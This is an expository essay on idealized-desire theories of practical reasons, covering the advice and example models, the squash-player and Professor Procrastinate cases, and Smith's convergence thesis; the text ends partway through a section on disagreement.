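# What an idealized agent would want, and how species, environment and society bear on it

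## Idealized desires and the places where circumstances enter

Idealized-desire theories in moral philosophy hold that a person's reasons, or her good, depend on what she would want if she knew more and made no mistakes in reasoning. The idealized agent is this improved version of her, and the actual agent is the person as she is. These reasons are normative, meaning that they count in favour of an action whether or not they move anyone.

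In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author trace the idea back at least to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered the proposal that a man's future good is whatever he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, finds an inspiration for it in John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges, according to which, if someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one of them for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that one does more for her well-being. Sobel counts Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among the later defenders of such accounts of well-being, and Bernard Williams, David Lewis and Michael Smith among those who have held similar views about reasons for action.

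Any view that appeals to an idealized agent's desires has to say how idealization treats the actual agent's circumstances, including her bodily needs, temperament, species and place in society. An idealized agent who had forgotten about thirst would be a poor guide for someone in a desert, and one who kept all of the actual agent's confusions would be no better a guide than the actual agent herself.

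### Gin and petrol

The usual illustration of why anyone idealizes comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, but it holds petrol. Williams considered whether the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, and saw grounds for both answers. It sounds odd to say that he does, and natural to say that he only thinks he does. Yet if he drinks it, his desire and his belief explain the action in the way that reasons generally explain actions. Williams concluded that the man has no such reason. He wanted an account of reasons to address the agent's rationality as well as the explanation of his actions, and he held that the reasons we can correctly ascribe to someone are ones he could also ascribe to himself after deliberating.

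Williams starts from what he calls the sub-Humean model, a simplification of David Hume's view, in which A has a reason to do X if and only if doing X would serve some desire of A's. He then adds that a desire gives no reason for an action if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong in thinking that the action would serve it. The man's desire to drink what is in this bottle depends on his false belief that the petrol in it is gin. His desire for gin does not depend on that belief, but drinking petrol would not satisfy it. He therefore has a reason to go and find some gin, but no reason to drink what is in the bottle.

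People who lack information can miss reasons they have, as well as believe in reasons they don't have. Sobel imagines someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and doesn't want it. He also describes a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Her case is harder than that of the man with the bottle, because he already wants the right thing and is only mistaken about what the bottle contains, while she may have to lose a desire she cares about a great deal.

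Williams's account of deliberation allows for that. Deliberating includes fitting several aims into one day, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, working out what would make for an entertaining evening, and imagining an outcome vividly enough to lose the desire for it or acquire a new one. It draws on what he calls the agent's subjective motivational set, or S, which contains loyalties, projects, emotional habits and dispositions to value things as well as plain desires. Williams set no sharp limits on the process and saw no fixed boundary between rational thought and conversion. He accepted that, as a result, it will be unclear in many cases what reasons an agent has.

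Deliberation still has to start from something in S. Williams considers a person who needs medicine but has no interest in his health. If his indifference does not come from a false belief, and no deliberation from his other motives would remove it, then on Williams's view he has no reason to take the medicine. Williams thought that we seldom know that someone meets these conditions, and that people who insist the patient has a reason often suspect that at some level he wants to be well. On this view, a bodily need gives a person a reason only by way of some motive.

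David Enoch has objected that desire theorists have no good ground for idealizing. In an analogy Sobel reports, checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong and improving the watch would be pointless. A theorist who improves people's desires therefore seems to assume a good that exists independently of those desires. Sobel replies that the improvement gives the agent an accurate view of her options. Someone who wants to know which ice cream he likes best cleans his palate between flavours to taste each one properly, with no prior view about which ought to win.

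That reply is convincing for corrections involving information and experience, but less so for some others that philosophers have proposed. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Michael Smith (2024) recalls that his earlier theory also required desires to be suitably general and to form a coherent and unified set. A wish to know what the options are really like does not obviously support that requirement.

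### The schema

Many versions of the view fit one pattern:

*A has a reason to do X in circumstances C if and only if A's idealized self would want A to do X in C.*

Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, discusses a closely related view from Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, on which A has a reason to φ in C only if "A+ wants A to φ in C". Here φ stands for any action, C for the circumstances, and A+ for a version of A who has and exercises all the capacities that bring her desires into line with principles of reason. The idealized self wants the actual agent to act in a certain way in the actual agent's situation. Philosophers call this the advice model, in contrast with an example model, on which one should do what one's idealized self would do in her own situation. On the advice model, the actual agent's circumstances are part of what the idealized self's desire is about.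 The drinker's idealized self knows that the bottle holds petrol, and wants the drinker, who is holding it, to put it down.

The schema does not specify everything that belongs in C. The agent's surroundings and body clearly do. Tubert also includes the agent's abilities and any of the agent's desires that do not rationally depend on other desires. Whether a desire can be a circumstance at all is disputed.

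### Lonnie and the reduction basis

"Moral Realism", Railton's 1986 essay reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), illustrates a person's good with the case of Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. Lonnie wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, which people often cannot detect by introspection. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen the dehydration. Plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even help with his homesickness.

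Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and with full information about his own constitution, capacities, history and surroundings and the laws of nature that govern them. Lonnie-Plus also reasons flawlessly from ends to means. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's actual condition. Lonnie-Plus knows what the milk would do, how distasteful Lonnie would find the clear liquids, and what further dehydration would be like. He would therefore want to want clear liquids, or at least want to act in a way that would satisfy such a want.

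Facts about Lonnie's body and surroundings determine this answer. If his ailment were one that milk relieves, or if every clear liquid in town came from a contaminated well, Lonnie-Plus would want something else for him, even though Lonnie-Plus would be just as intelligent and care about the same things.

Railton calls the facts that underlie a disposition its reduction basis, and he illustrates the term with sugar. To say that sugar tastes sweet to someone is to say that it produces a certain sensation in her in ordinary circumstances. That disposition rests on a complicated set of facts about her tongue and nerves, the sugar and the setting. Ordinary desires also have a reduction basis, since a person is built so that certain sorts of things attract her in certain sorts of settings. Idealized desires have one too, and in Lonnie's case it includes his existing tastes, his ability to acquire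 new ones, what continued dehydration would do to him, and the effects and availability of various drinks.

According to Railton, this basis makes it true that clear fluids are in Lonnie's interest, and his having that interest explains why Lonnie-Plus, his informed self, would want them, rather than the other way around. This fits a little awkwardly with Sobel, who lists Railton among the defenders of subjective accounts but defines those accounts as ones on which a person's desires ground her good and don't just track it. The two can be brought closer, because the basis includes Lonnie's tastes and his capacity to feel better or worse, so his psychology is still part of what makes clear fluids good for him. But on Railton's ordering, his body and the local drinks are also part of what makes them good for him, and not just things Lonnie-Plus knows about.

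Railton wants the notion of an interest to explain things, and he compares Lonnie with Tad, a traveller in the same state who wants clear liquids and drinks them. Tad perks up and Lonnie stays listless. Both acted on what they wanted, so the difference has to be explained partly by how well their wants matched their interests. In Railton's continuation, Lonnie drinks the milk, feels worse, sees a sign for 7-Up in a shop window and buys a few bottles because the taste is familiar. The next morning he is much better. After several such trips he has learned to want clear drinks when he is ill abroad, though he still has no idea why they work. Railton calls this feedback the wants/interests mechanism and admits that it is unreliable. People can live a normal life without ever noticing some of their most basic interests.

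Railton says that because individuals and their environments differ, we need not assume that everyone has the same interests, even the same intrinsic ones (those that do not depend on any further interest). But he adds that people will have similar interests to the extent that their reduction bases are similar. Members of one species share much of this basis by birth, and members of one society share more of it through the way they live.

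### Three inputs

The idealized desire can be written as a function:

*W = f(P, I, C)*

P is the agent's starting psychology, the desires and dispositions they have before idealization. I is the procedure that turns the actual agent into the idealized one. C is the actual agent's circumstances, and W is what the idealized agent wants the actual agent to do in them. For Lonnie, P contains the craving, the homesickness and the wish to feel better. I gives him full information and faultless reasoning about means. In C, he is dehydrated and in a foreign town where certain drinks are on sale. W is that he drink clear fluids.

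Changing any one input can change the result. If Lonnie's body had enough water (a change in C), the case for clear fluids would disappear. If Lonnie-Plus knew nothing about digestion (a change in I), he might well recommend milk. If Lonnie were indifferent to nausea and weakness, and remained so after full reflection (a change in P), he would be close to Williams's patient with no interest in his health, and it would no longer be obvious that his informed self would want the fluids for him.

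The inputs partly overlap. Lonnie's distaste for clear liquids is part of his starting psychology and also a fact about him that Lonnie-Plus takes into account. Some philosophers think P makes no difference in the end, because all fully rational agents would agree about what to want done in given circumstances (convergence). *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (Strandberg 2024) quotes Smith to the effect that circumstances alone determine whether an act is right.

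Species can affect each of the three inputs. It affects the starting psychology through inborn motives. In the 2018 lecture *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, Smith describes a man who resists eating an unhealthy dish by picturing the disappointment on his mother's face. This works in typical humans because they form close bonds with their mothers. Extraterrestrials who grew up without mothers might have nothing similar to draw on, and humans might find it hard to understand how they controlled themselves. Idealizing a human therefore starts from attachments that would be missing if we idealized such an extraterrestrial.

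The limits of a species' mind bear on the idealization procedure. Every thinking creature with a body has senses of limited resolution, a limited speed of thought and an imperfect memory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* notes. Railton removes all such limits from Lonnie-Plus. If the procedure is instead reflection that the agent herself could carry out, the limits remain, and some animals could carry out hardly any of it. In the introduction to a 2004 collection of essays, Smith reads Williams as requiring that an agent be able to grasp the fact that an action accords with her idealized desires, and takes this to explain why cats have no normative reasons. The 2018 lecture, by contrast, applies a standard for human action to a fish. If someone rigs its tank so that food seems to be where there is none, and the fish swims over and gets nothing, it has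 gone wrong by that standard, because a false picture of its surroundings has kept it from satisfying its desire. We can work out what the fish would do with a true picture, but it is much harder to say what it would want after vividly imagining another way of life.

Bodily needs and weaknesses belong to the circumstances. Smith observes in the same lecture that what counts as harming someone depends on the kind of body she has. Punching and slashing damage human bodies, so a ban on harm rules them out among humans, but it may not rule them out against extraterrestrials if fists and knives cannot damage them. Lonnie's need for water is a circumstance of the same kind.

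Society can affect idealized desires in the same three ways. One is through upbringing, which supplies part of the starting psychology. Williams uses Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, whose family presses him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his S would lead him to enlist by deliberation, so in Williams's sense he has no reason to. Williams grants that a man who believes family honour counts in favour of an action thereby has a motivation that could support such a reason. A brother who had absorbed the family's pride might therefore have a reason to enlist that Owen lacks, even though their circumstances are the same. Railton notes that culture lets people learn what is good for them over many lifetimes, but can just as well instil wants that go against their interests.

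The idealization procedure can depend on what a society knows. In Brandt's version, which he calls cognitive psychotherapy, a desire is rational if it would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, shows that these facts are the ones accepted by the science of the person's own day or supported by publicly accessible evidence. If Lonnie lived in a century whose physicians knew nothing about dehydration and had no evidence from which to work it out, Brandt's procedure might leave his craving for milk untouched. Railton's would still favor clear fluids, because Lonnie-Plus knows everything relevant, including what nobody in that century knows.

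Society is part of an agent's circumstances through its laws, customs and institutions. Smith mentions that the rules of clubs vary with the interests of the members, and the laws of states with the interests of whichever group has power. A driver who wants to get home unhurt has reason to keep left in one country and right in the next. Her idealized self can keep the same values in both countries but needs to know each country's traffic rules.

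### Basic and derived reasons

The driver's reasons change at the border in one sense but not in another. Similarly, Lonnie has reason to drink and a companion who has drunk water all day does not, yet "drink when dehydrated" holds for both of them. It requires no action from the companion, who isn't dehydrated. A derived reason follows from a more general reason together with facts about the circumstances, while a basic reason does not follow from a more general one in this way. Lonnie's reason to drink this bottle of 7-Up and the driver's reason to keep left are both derived.

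Schroeder (2005), in *Cudworth and Normative Explanations*, sets out how such derivations work. Rachel's poetry professor has told her to spend an hour every morning writing about whatever she is thinking about. On Monday she wakes up thinking of feather pillows, so she ought to write about them. On Thursday she wakes up thinking of Phil's smile, so she ought to write about that. A further duty, to write about what she is thinking about, helps explain why she ought to write about the smile. She has that further duty whether or not she is thinking about the smile, and the fact that she is thinking about it explains why writing about it is a way of fulfilling the duty. Schroeder calls this the Standard Model of normative explanation. Lonnie's case fits the model if he has a reason to keep his body in working order whether or not he is dehydrated, since his dehydration then explains why drinking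 clear fluids is a way of doing so.

The derivation can have more than one level. "Drink when dehydrated" relies on the fact that human bodies fail without water, and would not apply to a creature that could dry out without harm. Estlund (2016) lays out an argument of this form in *G. A. Cohen's critique of the original position*. It is normally wrong to hit people, partly because hitting hurts them. That fact supports the principle only if hurting people is normally wrong, which does not depend on whether hitting hurts. Cohen claims that every principle resting on facts has a deeper one that does not rest on those facts, and that the series ends in principles that rest on no facts. Estlund adds that a principle can be independent of the facts and still operate on them, in the sense that what it requires varies as they vary. The ban on hurting people operates on facts about bodies, so whether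 it forbids a punch depends on whether the punch would hurt.

With P and I fixed, the function gives a pattern of wants across all possible circumstances. A change in C alone moves the agent from one point in the pattern to another, as when Lonnie recovers, while a change in P or I can alter the pattern itself. But a change in wants that comes from C alone counts as merely derived only if some general want explains the pattern, as Rachel's assignment explains why she ought to write about pillows on Monday and a smile on Thursday. If an idealized agent wanted one thing in a drought and another in a flood, and no more general want of hers explained both, her reasons in the drought would not follow from anything that also held in the flood.

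An idealized-desire theory risks treating every difference in what people ought to do as derived from something they share. Schroeder points out that if all explanations of what people ought to do followed the Standard Model, any explicable difference between two people would have to go back to something that everyone ought to do. Suppose John ought to ski because he likes skiing, and Jim ought to help his sister Mary study for a law-school test. Both would have to follow from a common duty. An idealized-desire theorist could easily supply one by saying that everyone has reason to do whatever her idealized self would want. But then no difference in desire, however deep, would affect anyone's basic reasons, and it would be pointless to ask whether differences in species or upbringing do.

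Schroeder gives grounds for thinking that John's reason to ski need not follow from a further reason that everybody shares. Marcus is north of Chicago because he is in Milwaukee, and nobody supposes that this explanation works only if there is some other place that Marcus was north of all along. In the same way, a theorist can say that John has a reason to ski because his idealized self would want him to, and treat the schema as an account of what it is to have a reason rather than as a further reason. Estlund makes a related point about Rawls, whose principles of justice are those that people would choose in a hypothetical situation called the original position. One can always add a deeper principle, that institutions should meet whatever principles people would choose there, without changing the content of justice.

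Whether two people differ in their basic reasons depends on what their idealized selves want for its own sake. If John skis as a way to enjoy himself, he may share a basic reason with a man who hates snow and plays chess. But their basic reasons differ if John's idealized self wants him to ski for its own sake and the chess player's idealized self has no such desire.

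## The angry squash player and a temper that cannot be wished away

Lonnie's dehydration was a condition of his body, and his informed self took it into account. A bad temper is harder to classify because it limits what a person can safely do, as an illness might, but is also the sort of flaw that idealization removes.

The standard case comes from Gary Watson's 1975 article "Free Agency", and Michael Smith later adapted it. After a humiliating loss at squash, a man wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. If he were calm and fully rational, he would want to walk over and shake the winner's hand. But he is so furious that if he went near the winner now, he couldn't stop himself from hitting him. Philosophers who discuss the case mostly agree that he should leave the court and calm down.

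### Example and advice

Whether an idealized-desire theory reaches that verdict depends on whether it follows the advice model or the example model. Smith, in *Ethics and the A Priori*, defends the first and finds the second implausible. Southwood, in *Contractualism for Us as We Are*, writes out the difference as a pair of conditionals about what a person ought to do. With A for the actual player and A+ for the idealized one, they are:

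*Example model: A ought to do X if and only if A+ would want A+ to do X.*

*Advice model: A ought to do X if and only if A+ would want A to do X.*

On both models, A+ is calm and well informed, and he wants to shake hands with the opponent, which he could do safely. On the example model, this gives the actual player, A, a reason to walk over, but if A acted on it he would hit his opponent. On the advice model, A's reasons depend on what A+ wants A to do, not on what A+ wants to do himself. A+ knows how angry A is and what A would do if he got close, so he wants A to walk off without a word.

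Sušnik (2017) discusses a similar but nonviolent case in *Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances*. A man who keeps making logical mistakes could take a course in logic. His idealized self reasons perfectly and doesn't need the course, so on the example model the man has no reason to enrol, although the course is meant for people like him. On the advice model he does have a reason, because his idealized self would want him to enrol.

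Asking what A+ would do in exactly A's situation does not save the example model, because A's situation includes his rage. To be in that situation, A+ would have to take on the rage and the loss of control that comes with it, and he would then no longer be ideal. Richard Hare saw this kind of difficulty when he asked whether a person's likes and dislikes are "part of the shoes" that someone else steps into.

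Kawall (2002), in *Virtue Theory and Ideal Observers*, finds the same problem in virtue ethics. Many philosophers in that tradition have held that an action is right if and only if a virtuous person would do it in the circumstances. But a saint who has been slipped a strong hallucinogen might throw a child from a tall building to teach her to fly, and the definition would make that right. Kawall also imagines a drug addict whose tolerance is so high that he can rescue a child from a burning house after a large dose. No virtuous person could do this after the same dose, so by the definition the rescue would not be right. His remedy, which resembles the advice model, is to ask what an unimpaired, fully informed and virtuous observer would judge right for the person who has to act.

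### The choice in numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the temper. Suppose a civil handshake straight after the match is worth 10, a handshake a quarter of an hour later 6, going home without a word −2, and a blow to the face −100. If the player walks over at once, there is a 90 per cent chance that he will strike. If he goes outside to cool off first, the chance falls to 1 per cent. Walking over at once has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89, and cooling off first has one of 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × (−100) = 4.94. If we idealize the temper away, the chance of a blow is zero whatever he does.

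| Option | Temper held fixed | Temper idealized away |
|---|---|---|
| Walk over at once | −89 | 10 |
| Cool off, then come back | 4.94 | 6 |
| Go home | −2 | −2 |

If the player's temper is held fixed, it is best to cool off and come back, but without the temper it is best to walk straight over. The temper doesn't have to be extreme to make this difference, since walking straight over is better than cooling off only if the chance of a blow is below about 4.6 per cent.

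Each act, the handshake and the blow, has the same value in both columns of the calculation. A+ cares about courtesy and the opponent's safety whichever player he is advising, so an angry player and a placid one can share all their basic reasons and differ only in derived ones. The angry player's reason to leave derives from a reason not to injure people and a fact about his temper.

Pettit and Smith go further, in a passage that Tubert quotes, and hold that the player has no reason at all to walk over and shake hands. They may be right about doing it immediately, but courtesy to the winner still matters, which is why coming back after a quarter of an hour is better than going home.

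### The conditional fallacy

The example model's mistake is an instance of the conditional fallacy, which Shope (1978) named in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*. Many philosophical theories explain one thing by what would happen if something else were the case. Southwood's example is G. E. Moore's account of ability, on which a person is able to do something if and only if she would succeed if she chose to do it. Susan Wolf describes someone attacked on a dark street who is too paralysed by fear even to consider screaming. She would have screamed if she had chosen to, so on Moore's account she was able to scream. But to imagine her choosing to scream, we have to imagine her without the terror that made her unable to scream.

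Robert Johnson defined the fallacy in 1999 as overlooking ways in which the thing to be explained depends on the two halves of the conditional that explains it. In the squash case, the thing to be explained is the player's reason to keep away, which his rage gives him. The conditional begins "if he were fully rational", and if he were, he would not be enraged.

A theory that brings in an ideal advisor can still commit the conditional fallacy. Kate Manne holds that a person has a reason to do something only if she would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal advisor had reasoned with her. *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* (Hyun 2015) applies this to the man who is about to drink petrol. He has a reason to find out what is in the glass, but after a full talk with the advisor he would already know, so he would have no motive to find out. Manne answers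 that a shorter talk also counts, in which the advisor tells him only that the stuff isn't what he thinks and recommends that he look into it.

Hyun accepts this answer for the petrol case but offers another. Ms. Introvert has seen nobody for a very long time and is lonely, so she has an excellent reason to ring an old friend who is in town. But any conversation, however short, leaves her exhausted for weeks, so after talking to an advisor she would not want to call anyone. Talking to the advisor would already have relieved the loneliness that gave her the reason. Smith's advice model escapes this objection because the idealized self only has to want something for the actual person and never has to meet her.

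### How much of the player to hold fixed

The advisor therefore has to take the player's rage as given. But he can't take everything in the player's mind as given, or he would also have to defer to the desire to drink from the petrol bottle.

Tubert draws the line according to where a desire comes from. A motivated desire rests on another desire through reasoning. Someone who wants to take the number 5 bus because she wants to go to the beach should lose interest in the bus if she learns that it goes somewhere else. An unmotivated desire does not rest on another one, as when she simply wakes up longing for the beach. A motivated desire can be criticized if it rests on a mistake, as the desire to drink from the petrol bottle does, or if it outlives the desire that once supported it. Tubert thinks that unmotivated desires are not open to this kind of criticism, so the advisor must accept them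 as part of the circumstances, along with what the agent is capable of doing. The advisor idealizes only the reasoning that leads from these basic motives to action.

The squash player's wish to hit his opponent looks unmotivated, since he doesn't seem to want to hit him for the sake of anything further, though this isn't obvious. If it is unmotivated, the advisor must hold it constant. Tubert thinks that a strong craving for pickles may give someone a reason to eat some. Awkwardly, a sheer craving to smash a face would then seem to give the player some reason to do so. She could reply that the player's other desires, such as staying out of prison and not hurting people, easily outweigh this one. Anyone who thinks he has no reason whatever to hit his opponent will find that reply too weak. Smith doesn't face the problem in this form, because his idealized self lacks the wish and treats the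 player's wish purely as a danger.

Suppose instead that the wish is motivated, and the player wants to strike to undo his humiliation. A blow would only humiliate him further, so the wish rests on a mistake, and by Tubert's criterion the advisor should disregard it, as he does the desire to drink the petrol. But the player could still act on the mistaken desire, and an advisor who disregarded it altogether would send him across the court, where he might strike his opponent.

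The verdict holds either way, and it rests almost entirely on the other item on Tubert's list, the player's abilities. He cannot walk over without striking, and the advisor has to plan around that wherever the urge comes from. Unmotivated desires are a source of reasons, while abilities limit what the advisor can usefully recommend.

Tubert also uses the case against Pettit and Smith. They allow for external reasons, which apply to an agent who is unable to recognize or respond to them. Tubert points out that their advisor changes his recommendation when he sees that the player can't control himself. If he also adjusts for the player's inability to recognize or respond to certain considerations, he will never recommend acting on them, and no external reasons will be left. She compares the handshake to flying to work. We might wish that a friend could open her wings and get there on time,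 but we wouldn't advise it. Williams made the same point when he called "I cannot" a "stopper" to advice.

All this relies on the player's being unable to hold back. Many people with bad tempers could hold back and don't.

### Professor Procrastinate

If a vice counts as part of a person's circumstances, having it seems to let them escape a duty. A loser with a vile temper would be allowed to go home without walking over to shake hands, as a courteous loser ought to do. Philosophers have mostly debated this problem using another case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Holly Smith published the first version of that case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took it up in 1986.

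A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will ask someone else, get mediocre comments and receive a second-rate offer. If she agrees and then doesn't write them, the student will get no offer at all. Procrastinate is able to write the comments, but if she agreed, she would freely fail to write them.

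Actualists hold that Procrastinate ought to decline, because declining would actually turn out better than agreeing. Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her. The two sides can accept the same facts about what she is able to do, but they disagree about which sense of "can" determines the options that matter morally. In the looser sense, a person can do something later if each step towards it will be open to her when she gets there. In the stricter sense, which Holly Smith came to prefer, she can do it only if she would do it later given that she wanted to now. Procrastinate can write the comments in the looser sense, but perhaps not in the stricter one.

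Critics complain that actualism lets Procrastinate off too easily, since she avoids an obligation merely by being disposed to neglect it. The complaint has more force when the stakes are higher. A murderer might be disposed to kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today, but nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill someone today, even though he could kill nobody on either day.

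Possibilism has unattractive results too. It implies that Procrastinate ought to agree even if her failure would drive the student to suicide. Possibilists can also be lenient with a vice. Apathetic Andy will give his spare money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he finds tedious. If he plays video games tonight, he will spend the money on more games. Possibilists hold that he may play, because he could play tonight and still give the money to charity tomorrow.

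Jackson and Pargetter reply to the complaint about excuses by making each obligation relative to a set of options. If the options are agreeing and declining, Procrastinate ought to decline. If they are whole courses of action, she ought to agree and write the comments. She can't do both, but she can avoid doing wrong, because if she were going to write the comments, it would no longer be true that she ought to decline. Their view requires rejecting a principle that looks hard to deny, that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Critics also object that the view gives her no guidance on which obligation to act on.

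Possibilists can separate unconditional obligations from conditional ones. Procrastinate ought to agree and write the comments, but given that she won't write them, she ought to decline. Southwood uses a similar distinction to explain why someone who shouts at his spouse and then apologizes does better than someone who shouts and stays nasty, although both were wrong to shout. A squash player who could control himself but won't would then be at fault for not shaking hands, and at fault a second time if he went over and hit his opponent. Timmerman describes a hybrid view with a practical "ought" that takes a person's failings into account. Doing something wrong now can be what that person practically ought to do, if it keeps her from doing something worse later. On either view, the man who leaves the court may be doing what he should in the situation and still be at fault.

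Some possibilists also deny that good advice shows what a person ought to do. Fred Feldman imagines an ornery child who always does the opposite of what we tell him. Hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, so we should tell him to turn left, but he still ought to turn right. This is a good point about spoken advice, but Smith's advice model concerns what the idealized self wants the actual person to do. The child's idealized self would want him to turn right, even though we should tell him to turn left.

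Talking about what A+ wants doesn't settle the squash case, however. A+ would most like A to walk over and shake hands without hitting anyone. He wants A to leave only if that option is unavailable, so we can't reach a verdict using the schema without an account of which options are available.

Southwood raises a related worry, the concessional fallacy, which a theory commits when it makes undue concessions to people as they are. Suppose affluent people ought to give some fixed share of their income to those in dire need, and almost none of them will. A theory that lowered the share for that reason would get the obligation wrong. Southwood thinks Smith's advice model avoids this mistake, because a stingy person's idealized self can still want her to give the full share. But then, if the squash player could control himself and won't, his idealized self can want him to shake hands, so the advice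 to leave depends on his being unable to control himself.

Smith and Jeanette Kennett argue that a weak-willed person has the capacity to bring her desires into line with what she believes she has reason to do but fails to exercise it, while a compulsive person lacks that capacity. Smith thinks the idea of an unexercised capacity is the hardest problem in his collection, and he doubts that his proposal about it entirely succeeds.

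Securitism offers a more practical test. Its defenders hold that a fact about what an agent would do bears on her present obligation only if she now lacks a certain kind of control over it. If the player could secure a civil handshake by resolving now to count to ten and keep his racquet behind his back, his temper is no excuse, and he should make the resolution and go over. If he would hit his opponent whatever he resolved, his advisor has to treat his temper like a broken leg. This seems the best answer to the worry about excuses, because a vice then excuses the player only from what it now makes him unable to do, not from working on his temper before the next match.

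### Advice that might not move anyone

The example model clearly connects reasons with motives, since the idealized self wants to perform the action himself. Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, argues that the advice model loses this connection. A+ wants A to leave the court, but A+ has no desire to leave it himself, and it doesn't follow that A has one either. In Johnson's view, the model connects reasons with advice, when it was supposed to connect them with motivation. He also thinks the example model can easily accommodate Smith's counterexamples.

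Sušnik retells a later case of Johnson's that shows the gap clearly. A man wakes up believing that he is James Bond. His idealized self, who is not deluded and doesn't need a doctor, would want him to see one. But the actual man can't see that anything is wrong with him. He might end up at the hospital for some other reason, but his delusion can't be his reason for going.

This matters because Williams held that if someone has a reason to do something, it must be possible for him to do it for that reason. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, asks what "possible" could mean here. If any possible world will do, the condition excludes very little. A person with no interest in counting blades of grass might acquire one through radical brain surgery, so facts about the grass would meet the condition. If the motive has to come from sound deliberation from the person's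 present motives, the condition just repeats Williams's theory of reasons and can't support it. Sobel concludes that we should give up the condition. A person's motives can still make it true that he has a reason, even if no version of him would act on it.

Tubert keeps the condition and tries to meet it. She holds fixed the agent's unmotivated desires and his capacity to recognize considerations, and requires only that in some possible world he acts for the reason in question in those circumstances. The squash player can pass this test. He may know from past matches what he is like after a defeat, and people do walk out of rooms because they are afraid of what they will do if they stay. The man who thinks he is James Bond seems to fail it. Tubert's view appears to imply that his illness gives him no reason to see a doctor as long as he can't recognize it. That is hard to accept, because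 his inability to recognize it is part of what is wrong with him. Sobel can say that he has this reason, but only by allowing that a person may have reasons he could never act on.

Tubert argues that we still need the advisor, even when he respects the limits of the person he advises, because those limits are sometimes what prevent the person from reasoning soundly. We can't ask what a sound reasoner would do while he is failing to reason soundly, so we need one figure who reasons well and another who has to act.

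Separating the actual agent from the idealized one raises the question of how the two are related. Sobel remarks that idealization changes us so much that it would be surprising if the same things were good for us before and after. Sušnik asks why the player should listen to his own idealized self in particular, when any well-informed, rational advisor might do as well. Smith can accept that any such advisor would do, since he believes that idealized agents would converge in their desires. Williams thought that agents might still differ after idealization, and he wanted a claim about someone's reasons to be distinctively about that person. He warned that problems like these can arise whenever the actual and improved agents differ at all. He required only a sound deliberative route to the action, and allowed that an unconscious obstacle might have to be removed before the person could follow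 it.

Connie Rosati's proposal about a person's good, which Sobel discusses, gives the actual person a say in how we idealize her. What the person would want for herself under a set of idealized conditions counts only if she would care about it when reflecting in the best conditions people can normally attain. The squash player could meet this requirement if, on a quiet evening at home, he cared about what a calm and informed version of himself would want him to do after a defeat, even if he didn't care about it on the court. The requirement helps less with the man who thinks he is James Bond, unless his delusion lifts long enough for him to reflect.

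## Wine drinkers, beer drinkers and whether a desire can be a circumstance

The squash player's advisor treated his rage as a danger to plan around. A liking for wine is also part of a person's psychology, but it doesn't stop her from doing anything, and it seems to count in favour of going where the wine is good. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith classed such likings as circumstances too, to defend the view that reasons are fundamentally the same for everyone.

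### The wine bar

Smith prefers beer to wine, and he imagines talking to someone with the opposite preference. The local wine bar sells very good wine, which gives the other person a reason to go there but gives Smith none. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, quotes Smith's explanation that a preference is "a relevant feature of our circumstances". Smith can agree that he would also have a reason to go if he preferred wine. So they both accept that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a bar that sells good wine, though this applies to only one of them.

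The example removes an obvious objection to Smith's claim about convergence:

*There is a reason to do X in C only if all fully rational agents would want X done in C.*

Smith's fully rational agents have no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones. They also deliberate correctly, which includes making their desires as coherent and unified as they can. In terms of the function W = f(P, I, C), his claim is that for any two starting psychologies P₁ and P₂,

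*f(P₁, I, C) = f(P₂, I, C).*

"All" covers every possible agent, not just every human being. Smith explained why in 2024. If everyone in the actual world wanted only for there to be as much pleasure as possible, their agreement would be luck, and the moral facts would be different in a possible world where everyone wanted something else.

It also matters what counts as wanting the same thing. If Ann and Bob both want Ann to have the larger slice of cake, they want the same state of the world. If each wants the larger slice for himself or herself, they want different states of the world, but their desires have the same *de se* content (content about oneself). Sobel takes Smith to require the second kind of agreement. In the wine case, every rational agent would have to want herself to go to a good wine bar in the situation where she likes wine and lives near one.

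Smith held that our concept of a reason requires that rational agents would converge in their desires, and that we have grounds to expect they would. Dalsotto (2018) points out in *Is Convergence in Desires Possible?* that if the concept does require convergence and rational agents would not converge, then all our claims about normative reasons are false.

### Why differences in desire looked arbitrary

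One of Smith's arguments for requiring convergence starts from disagreement. If one person says that there is a reason to do something and another denies it, they seem to contradict each other. But if each meant only "a reason given my desires", both could be right. Howard (2024) compares this with politeness in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*. People from groups with different codes of etiquette may argue about whether a guest was rude, even though each means rude by their own group's code.

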